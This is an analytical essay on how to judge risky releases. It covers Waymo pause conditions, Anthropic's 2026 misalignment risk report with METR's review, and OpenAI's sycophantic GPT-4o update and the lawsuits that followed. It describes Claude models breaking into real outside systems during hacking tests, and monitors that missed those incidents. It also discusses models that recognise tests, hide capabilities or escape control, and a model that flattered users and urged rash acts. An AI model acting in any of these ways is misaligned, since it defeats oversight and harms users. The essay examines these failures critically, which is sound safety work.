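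Pausing service is easier to justify on freeways. Waymo has published no evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers there, so it cannot claim that a pause would lead to more deaths. Many freeway trips can also be made on city streets, where Waymo's record is good. The nationwide freeway pause shows that the company can stop using freeways without closing the service.

Waymo had committees that decided when to update the software and when to file a recall, but in Austin it seems to have lacked a condition for suspending service that people outside the company could see. Koopman proposes that regulators give driverless fleets something like the penalty points that human drivers collect, with enough points leading to a suspension or to a ban from the situations where the fleet collected them. A company could also write such a condition into its safety case before release, for example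 that two illegal passes after a declared repair will take its cars off the road during school hours in that city. Engineers would then choose the threshold before they knew how much revenue it would cost.

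## Anthropic's 2026 risk report: judging a risk that cannot be counted

Waymo can compare its crashes with those of human drivers because both have happened many times. Engineers have no such figures for a catastrophe that has never happened, so they have to argue that it is unlikely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published such an argument in its August *Risk Report* (2026). It concluded that, as of 15 July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed the argument in October. METR thought the conclusion was probably right but inadequately supported.

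### Why there is no rate to measure

ChatGPT brought language models to a mass public in November 2022, and no model has caused a catastrophe in the four years since. The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few years, but the formula behind it still works. Solving (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.53, so we can say with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe is below 53 percent a year. This bound holds only if the models of 2026 are no more dangerous than those of 2022.

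Counting conversations instead of years gives a far larger sample but does not help much. A model that would do serious harm only if it controlled something important could complete billions of harmless conversations before it had that control. Nuclear reactor designers have also seen few disasters, but they can measure how often pumps and valves fail and combine those rates to estimate the risk of an accident. Nobody has comparable rates for the steps by which an AI system might cause a catastrophe.

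### How Anthropic's argument works

Anthropic calls a model's computation misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave). The definition excludes honest mistakes.

The argument covers eight pathways to catastrophe. These include a model sabotaging safety research, corrupting the training of its successors, escaping the company's control, or undermining decisions inside a major government. The main models covered are Mythos 5 and Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally and describes as somewhat more capable.

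Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. It has reason to believe that some exists, and calls this "known". Unknown misalignment can be "pervasive", meaning that it appears across a broad range of inputs, or "context-dependent", meaning that it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. The risk from each kind is a product of three factors:

risk = (probability that the misalignment exists) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

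The total risk is the sum of the risks from the three kinds. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this an accounting identity, which is true but of little use to anyone who cannot measure the factors. It does show what Anthropic has to argue for each kind. For example, the probability of known misalignment is close to 1, so Anthropic can only argue that the harm would be small or that safeguards would prevent it.

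The first six of Anthropic's eight claims address these factors. The table lists these claims and the main support for each, based partly on Mowshowitz's description.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | In tests, models were poor at complex reasoning without writing it down and at concealing their actions |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The misbehaviour that Anthropic has observed so far |
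| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models; experience with adversarially designed training; how Anthropic trained these models; an alignment assessment |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Mostly experience with Anthropic's models |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring, restricted environments, code review and security; a model would probably give itself away at least once |
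| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Partly the lack of covert capabilities |

Anthropic's other two claims are that its list of pathways is sufficient and that the risk from misalignment someone has deliberately engineered is low.

Anthropic is less confident about context-dependent misalignment than about pervasive misalignment. It also lists four ways it could be wrong. The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes that if its claim about covert capabilities is false, many of its other claims fail too.

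Anthropic wrote that its claims taken together would support a risk rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. In an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that would require a model to work reliably and undetected for a long time, but less about harms that a single action could cause.

### The incidents behind the higher rating

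Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating to "low".

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations during tests of hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

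Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while assembling material for METR, the company noticed that the search had missed some transcripts. These contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

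These incidents are weak evidence that the models are disposed to do harm, since the models had been told the targets were simulated. They matter much more for the claim that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, because that depends on someone noticing when a model does something it should not. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did not notice these incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

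The same report disclosed another gap, this one in the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters did not cover the contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap belongs to the report's separate section on weapons, but it shows that a safeguard can be missing for eleven months at a company that believes in it.

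### What METR concluded

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public version, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but for different reasons from those the company stressed.

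They broadly agreed with Anthropic on capability, and thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This is close to the claim about covert capabilities, and the other parts of the argument depend on it most.

They gave less credit to alignment training, which matters most for the claims about unknown misalignment. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

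They also gave less credit to safeguards, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident that safeguards would prevent harm.

The reason a risk is low matters as much as the rating. Good monitoring could still protect people when the next model arrives, provided engineers retest the monitoring, but limited capability protects them only until the company builds a more capable model, which it is trying to do. If METR is right, Anthropic's rating could become wrong even if no safeguard gets worse.

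Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review but did neither. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, its feedback before publication led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change their conclusions.

Mowshowitz reached a similar overall judgement and went further on individual claims. He thinks the models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now, and that Anthropic would probably have noticed pervasive misalignment. He finds the argument about context-dependent misalignment weak because it rests on little more than the company's experience. He rejects the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to contain unknown pervasive misalignment, because such misalignment would already have escaped every test that should have revealed it. Anthropic would then have been badly wrong about its models and would have little reason to trust its safeguards against them.

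He also rejects the claim that the list of pathways is sufficient. Anthropic prepared an answer to each of the eight pathways, so its success with those eight is weak evidence about one that nobody listed. Mowshowitz adds that the definition of misalignment excludes too much. He points to failures at OpenAI that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks most of the harm in that case was incidental to what the models were trying to do.

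METR had already made the same kind of criticism in May 2026, when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's February report, on the risk that a model could automate research (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It said it had relied on its own tests and on the absence of any public report of such automation. Anthropic's staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

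An engineer who reaches the right conclusion on inadequate evidence is partly lucky, because the same method could rate a model's risk as "low" when it is not. Engineers are responsible to the public for how they reach a decision as well as for its outcome.

### What would make such an argument good

A premise is useful if evidence could show it to be false. The claim about covert capabilities passes this test fairly well, because a model that did well on the relevant tasks would count against it. Anthropic could also test the claim about safeguards by planting staged misbehaviour among its records and publishing the share that its monitors catch. It is much harder to see what, short of a catastrophe, could refute "threat modeling is sufficient". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims are generally too imprecise to verify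 or disprove. Cotra works on METR's investigations but wrote in a personal capacity.

The evidence also has to be something that would look different if the risk were high. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and gives it a test that a safe model would pass 99 percent of the time and a dangerous one 10 percent of the time. If the model passes, the engineer's estimate should fall to about 1 percent. But if a dangerous model can recognise the test and behave well during it, it might pass 95 percent of the time, and then the same result should lower the estimate only to 9.6 percent.

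This is why engineers worry about "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Anthropic argues that this awareness only partly undermines the alignment assessment. Mowshowitz replies that it would undermine the assessment much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. He seems right to make the point conditional, because engineers need to know how a dangerous model would do on the test, and results from models that are probably safe are weak evidence of that.

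Several pieces of evidence are stronger than one only if they can fail separately. Anthropic concludes that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence, two of which it rates as making such misalignment "unlikely" and two as making it "somewhat unlikely". Suppose the probability of misalignment starts at 10 percent and each line divides the odds by three. Four independent lines would lower the probability to about 0.14 percent. But if all four depend on the same assumption, for example that Anthropic's tests would have exposed misalignment in earlier models too, together they may lower the odds little more than one line would, leaving the probability near 3.6 percent.

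An argument about a changing product also needs an end date. Anthropic's argument covers its models as of 15 July, but the company published the report a month later, and METR's review came more than two months after that. Mowshowitz remarked that a month's delay now seemed long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier. A date alone isn't enough, because a company can train a much more capable model within weeks. Since METR thinks the argument depends mainly on the models' limited capability, it should lapse as soon as a new model does clearly better on the tests of covert capability, or as soon as the company gives its models access to more important systems.

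### A word or a number

The rating "low" leaves the size of the risk unclear. One reader may take it to mean a one-in-a-million chance and another a one-in-a-hundred chance, which is 10,000 times higher. Without at least a range, nobody can compare the risk with the model's benefits or add it to the risks from other companies. The meaning of verbal ratings can also shift over time, because the people who assign them get used to more dangerous models.

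A number can hide the reasoning behind it. AECL's estimate of 10⁻¹¹ for a wrong energy setting on the Therac-25 looked more scientific than the word "low" would have, and was worse, because the word would not have suggested that anyone had measured anything. A single figure also conceals the possibility that the whole argument is wrong. Suppose that a sound argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million a year. If there is a 5 percent chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the true chance in that case is 1 in 100, the overall chance is

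0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so further work on the one-in-a-million part would be wasted effort. Anthropic's step from "very low" to "low" is a verbal version of this correction. A wide numerical range, published with the argument and with the main ways it could fail, would tell the public more than either a word or a single figure.

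### How independent are the reviewers?

Outside review proved useful before METR reached any conclusion, because Anthropic found the transcripts containing its fourth incident while preparing material for METR. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. That review included the useful concern that Anthropic might have trained its models on material too close to its alignment tests, but a model cannot independently review its own safety.

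On 15 October Anthropic expanded METR's access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it promised a METR team access like that of its own employees, and said that evaluators need expertise and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. In a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 春夏冬 (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked under the older, weaker terms.

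*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

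METR's published criticisms are evidence that it doesn't approve whatever it is given. But it has agreed each time that the risk was low, so the criticisms have done Anthropic little harm, and nobody yet knows what would happen if it disagreed. Gyges is right that METR's authority is limited, since it can publish a warning but can't stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors don't need a bank's permission to enter.

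### Publish the evidence or only the verdict?

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives this information to evaluators and has them share their evidence and conclusions. The security reason is a good one, because a detailed public account of what its monitors miss would make them easier to defeat.

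The commercial reason is more doubtful. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That could serve safety as well as profit, since faster competitors might take more risks, but outsiders cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

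Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their judgement. Companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, so secrecy slows the spread of good practice. Scientists who have nothing to gain from faster development need the facts to contribute to safety standards. Published evidence also lets outsiders see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

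Because of one redaction, the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report could leave readers with different impressions of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version called the speedup significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

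The difference matters because Anthropic watches for such acceleration as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but says the July models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could have published "about two, and possibly more" without telling competitors how it achieved the speed-up.

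A reasonable rule is that a company may withhold details but not leave the public with a more reassuring picture than the full evidence supports. METR's newer terms partly satisfy this rule by letting it disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR should also be free to say whether that material made its findings more or less reassuring, as Jurkovic and colleagues did when they wrote that the withheld examples had lowered their opinion of the monitoring.

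Critics should also not punish disclosure. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. If companies decide that silence is safer, the public will learn less about problems like the missing filters and the unnoticed break-ins.

### What laws and commitments require

American states have started to require parts of this practice. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to publish safety frameworks. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require the same of developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws also require reports of serious incidents. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026),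 Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already taken part in a pilot of outside review early in the year, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes.

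A duty to publish a framework does not settle what it must contain. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not provide enough assurance of safety. Calvin also objects that a second, weaker framework has no binding rules on the company's internal use of its models, where most of the eight pathways begin. Amodei replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility, and pointed to sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its support for SB 53.

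Changing a threshold can be reasonable, because one written before anyone understood the risk may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But Anthropic's August report also introduced new wording for its thresholds on automated research and biological weapons, so the same company sets the thresholds, judges whether its models have reached them and decides when to change them. Mowshowitz would allow a company to loosen a threshold on good evidence, but would demand much stronger evidence when a model is already close to crossing it. An outside auditor could enforce this by testing each new model against both the old and new thresholds and publishing the results.

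## GPT-4o in April 2025: a release made over testers' doubts

METR could dispute Anthropic's argument about risk because Anthropic had written it down. In April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o. The main evidence against releasing it was only an impression among some of the company's expert testers that the new version was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

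The update changed GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI had launched in ChatGPT in May 2024. Developers call a model's tendency to please its users "sycophancy". OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from this account, which is the company's own. In it, OpenAI describes its explanation of the cause as an early assessment, but admits to a good deal.

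### How the update came to favour flattery

OpenAI starts with a model trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

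The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The company believes that the new signal and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

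A simplified example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is *w* × (primary signal) + (1 − *w*) × (user ratings), where *w* starts at 0.90. Three teams each propose a change that lowers *w* by 0.12.

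| Version | *w* | Reward for honest answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| With any one change | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| With all three | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Each team would find that honesty is still rewarded more than flattery. Flattery is rewarded more only when *w* falls below 4/7, or about 0.57, and no single change lowers it that far. OpenAI did not publish its real weights, but its engineers often work similarly, testing many small adjustments independently before combining them into one model.

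### What each test missed

OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, using four methods. The first was a large set of offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but that work had not become part of the release process.

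The safety evaluations could block a launch. They focused on malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. A lonely person who wants approval for a rash decision isn't malicious and may never ask for anything forbidden.

OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. It looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. The users seemed to like the update, but people tend to like flattery, so the results could have looked good whether or not the model had become sycophantic. If training on thumbs-up ratings had pushed the model towards flattery, more thumbs-up ratings were poor evidence that it had not gone too far. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

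In the last check, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talked to the model. This was the only test that picked up a problem. Several testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to put the results of automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of these testers' judgement.

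### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI says it considered whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' subjective warnings, but launched it because the users who had tried it responded well. It now calls that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the early results over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users had the update for about four days.

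OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Users who noticed that ChatGPT had suddenly become more enthusiastic about their ideas had no easy way to find out why.

### Which promises did OpenAI keep?

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce updates along with their known limitations, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.

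OpenAI kept its promise about testing, at least in part. The system card for GPT-5, a safety document published in August 2025, included sycophancy results and reported that the main model did almost three times better than GPT-4o. On 27 October, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future releases. Almost six months earlier, it had acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance was not part of the release process.

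The promise to block launches matters most and is the hardest to check. If OpenAI has since held back a model because its testers were uneasy, outsiders would know only if the company told them. It could publish each year how many releases its testers had questioned, how many it had delayed and what it had found. The promise to use volunteers "in some cases" is so vague that it would be difficult to break.

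### Was it reasonable to launch?

The case for launching was stronger than it looks in hindsight. The testers could not identify a particular danger. People who test a new version for hours often find something odd about it, and a company that stopped for every such remark would seldom release anything. The update included real improvements, and even a small improvement adds up over 500 million weekly users. OpenAI could also reverse the update quickly, as it later did, and it argues that real-world use reveals subtle problems that tests miss.

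How much weight the testers' doubts deserved depends partly on how often their earlier doubts had proved right. If they had felt uneasy about every previous update and those had turned out well, their unease about this one would be weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI did not disclose the testers' record, which would have been short because GPT-4o had received only five major updates in about a year.

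Reversibility is a weaker argument for releasing a model than it seems, because restoring the old model, which OpenAI could do in a day, would not undo what people had done on the new one's advice. Someone who had left a job or stopped taking a medicine over the weekend would still face the consequences after the rollback.

The burden of proof lay with the people who wanted to launch, because they were proposing to change a product that hundreds of millions of people already used. Good results could have met that burden if they had addressed the testers' concern about the model's behaviour. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so its positive results did not address that concern.

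Engineers know this mistake from the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold because they feared that the rubber seals would fail, but they could not quantify the risk. Thiokol's managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, later testified that they had found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would not work, and could not. The stakes at OpenAI were different, but its testers were in a similar position, because they had a doubt they could not quantify while other results seemed to prove that the model was ready.

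Delaying the release would have done little harm. Users would have kept the version that OpenAI restored a few days later, so nobody would have lost a service. Waymo could at least argue that pausing its cars would replace them with more dangerous drivers, but OpenAI had no comparable argument. It would have lost some time in a competitive market, and users would have waited a little longer for fresher data and better memory.

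We can roughly compare launching with waiting. Let *p* be the chance that the testers' concern is real, *q* the chance that a delay would reveal the problem, *L* the harm from launching a faulty update and *D* the harm from the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *D*. If *p* is 10 percent and *q* is 50 percent, OpenAI should wait whenever a faulty launch would do more than 20 times as much harm as the delay. This condition seems easy to meet, because delaying a personality update by a week does little harm, while a faulty one could reinforce the delusions of people who are already ill.

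A delay achieves nothing if nobody investigates, so the value of *q* matters. OpenAI could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, written a few hundred prompts in which a user states a false belief or a reckless plan, and compared how often the old and new versions agreed with the user. An engineering team could probably do this within a week.

A company should pause a release over an unquantified warning when the warning comes from people with relevant experience, concerns something the tests do not measure, and involves a problem that could cause serious harm. To keep a vague objection from becoming a permanent veto, the pause should have a deadline and a named person responsible for designing a test for the concern. If the test finds nothing, the company can launch with better evidence than it had before.

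Instead of updating everyone within about a day, OpenAI could also have started by giving the new version to 1 percent of its users, or 5 million people, for a week or two. This would have exposed far fewer people while still letting the company learn from real use, provided that it measured more than whether people liked the answers.

### Small rates among 800 million users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society noted that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and this group overlaps with the first.

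If ChatGPT responded as intended to 99 percent of the 1.2 million, it would still respond badly to 12,000 people a week. OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. Its clinical reviewers agreed with one another about which answers were acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

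The same arithmetic shows why a small trial could not have revealed this kind of harm. OpenAI did not say how many people took part in the April trial, but suppose there were 10,000. At a rate of 0.15 percent, about 15 of them would have had such conversations in a week, too few to noticeably change an average of everyone's ratings. Even if the update harmed none of the 15, the true rate of harm among such users could still be as high as 18 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 500 million weekly users, that would be up to about 135,000 people.

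The 0.15 percent figure is uncertain because the conversations are rare and hard to detect. Suppose the true share is 0.1 percent, and a detector finds 80 percent of those users but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It would flag 0.18 percent of all users, and more than half of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that its estimates may change substantially.

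The figure also does not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. In an American federal survey for 2023, about 1.4 percent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them. Some may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, and it may help some and harm others. The estimate also dates from six months after the April update, and ChatGPT's default model had changed by then.

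Better evidence would come from comparing similar people who used different versions of the model. OpenAI's A/B tests already do this, but they measure ratings and usage. If the company also counted signs of distress that appeared after several weeks of use, it could learn whether one version caused more distress than another. Such a test would need an independent ethics board and a rule for stopping early, as a medical trial does.

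### What the families and states allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so his parents' case concerns the earlier version of GPT-4o. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Fortune (2025) reported that they allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations were but did not end them. Their lawyer says the company rushed a dangerous version to market.

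OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the suit, it said that Raine had shown risk factors for self-harm for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also argued that he had got around ChatGPT's safeguards and failed to heed warnings, and that other people had not responded to his distress (1001rss, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*). The family's lawyer objected that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work.

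If the figure of 100 is right, either side could use it. It suggests that ChatGPT responded to the danger, but also that the model repeatedly treated the conversation as dangerous and that advice to seek help was not enough. Under ISO/IEC's order of protective measures, a maker should not rely on a warning if it could reasonably have provided a stronger safeguard.

Seven more suits, filed in November 2025, allege that OpenAI limited its safety testing to release GPT-4o sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). In December, the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son also sued. Fortune (2025) described this as the first case to link a chatbot to a homicide. The woman took no part in her son's conversations with the chatbot. The suit seeks damages and an order requiring safeguards. In Florida, OpenAI is fighting a woman's claim over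 the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

On 3 February 2026 a judge combined twelve of the California cases for joint management, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported this, while the Raines opposed it. The plaintiffs who requested it allege that ChatGPT's memory, humanlike manner, constant availability and sycophancy created a harmful dependency. The number of coordinated cases had reached 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, about six months after OpenAI announced its improvements. His family alleges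 that the chatbot encouraged a bleak philosophy and did not end the conversation when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, alleging that they had ignored safety warnings and released a product they knew was harmful. The state wants civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and that they cite its models' sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged.

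The states' main charge may be easier to prove than the families' claims. In a deceptive advertising case, a state generally has to show that the company misled consumers, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Causation is difficult to prove when the person had other troubles and no one can know what would have happened without the chatbot.

As of December 2026, these are still allegations. Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination in San Francisco in February. Judge Ethan Schulman now handles the cases and approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related suit over the Connecticut deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judges did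 not find in any of these rulings that ChatGPT was defective or that it caused a death.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Under strict product liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. These rules traditionally cover goods, not services. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". If the court agrees, the families will have to rely on other claims, such as negligence, which would require them to show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

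American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product or a service. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a 2025 Florida ruling against Character Technologies, another chatbot company, which also argued that it provided a service. The court treated the company's chatbot as a product for claims about specific design features. Courts have also disagreed about social media, with one calling Facebook more like a service and another examining each feature separately.

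Companies can also argue that a chatbot's answers are speech protected by the First Amendment, which the Florida court was not prepared to accept at that stage. They may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from claims over other people's content. That defence seems weaker for a chatbot than for a social network, because the company's own model writes the answers.

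Looking at individual features seems most sensible. A complaint that ChatGPT gave one person bad advice resembles a complaint about a service or a book, but a complaint that OpenAI's training made the model flatter everyone concerns a design choice, which the company tested and shipped to all its users like any other product.

A plaintiff alleging a design defect often has to show that a safer design was feasible. This is hard to show for a language model, because engineers usually cannot trace an answer to a particular design decision. The April update is an exception, since a less sycophantic version already existed and OpenAI restored it in about a day. But the existence of that version helps only people harmed in the few days the update was live. Someone harmed by an earlier or later version would need to identify a different alternative.

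The European Union has largely answered this question through legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive defines software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems and software supplied as an online service. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore be much less useful in the EU.

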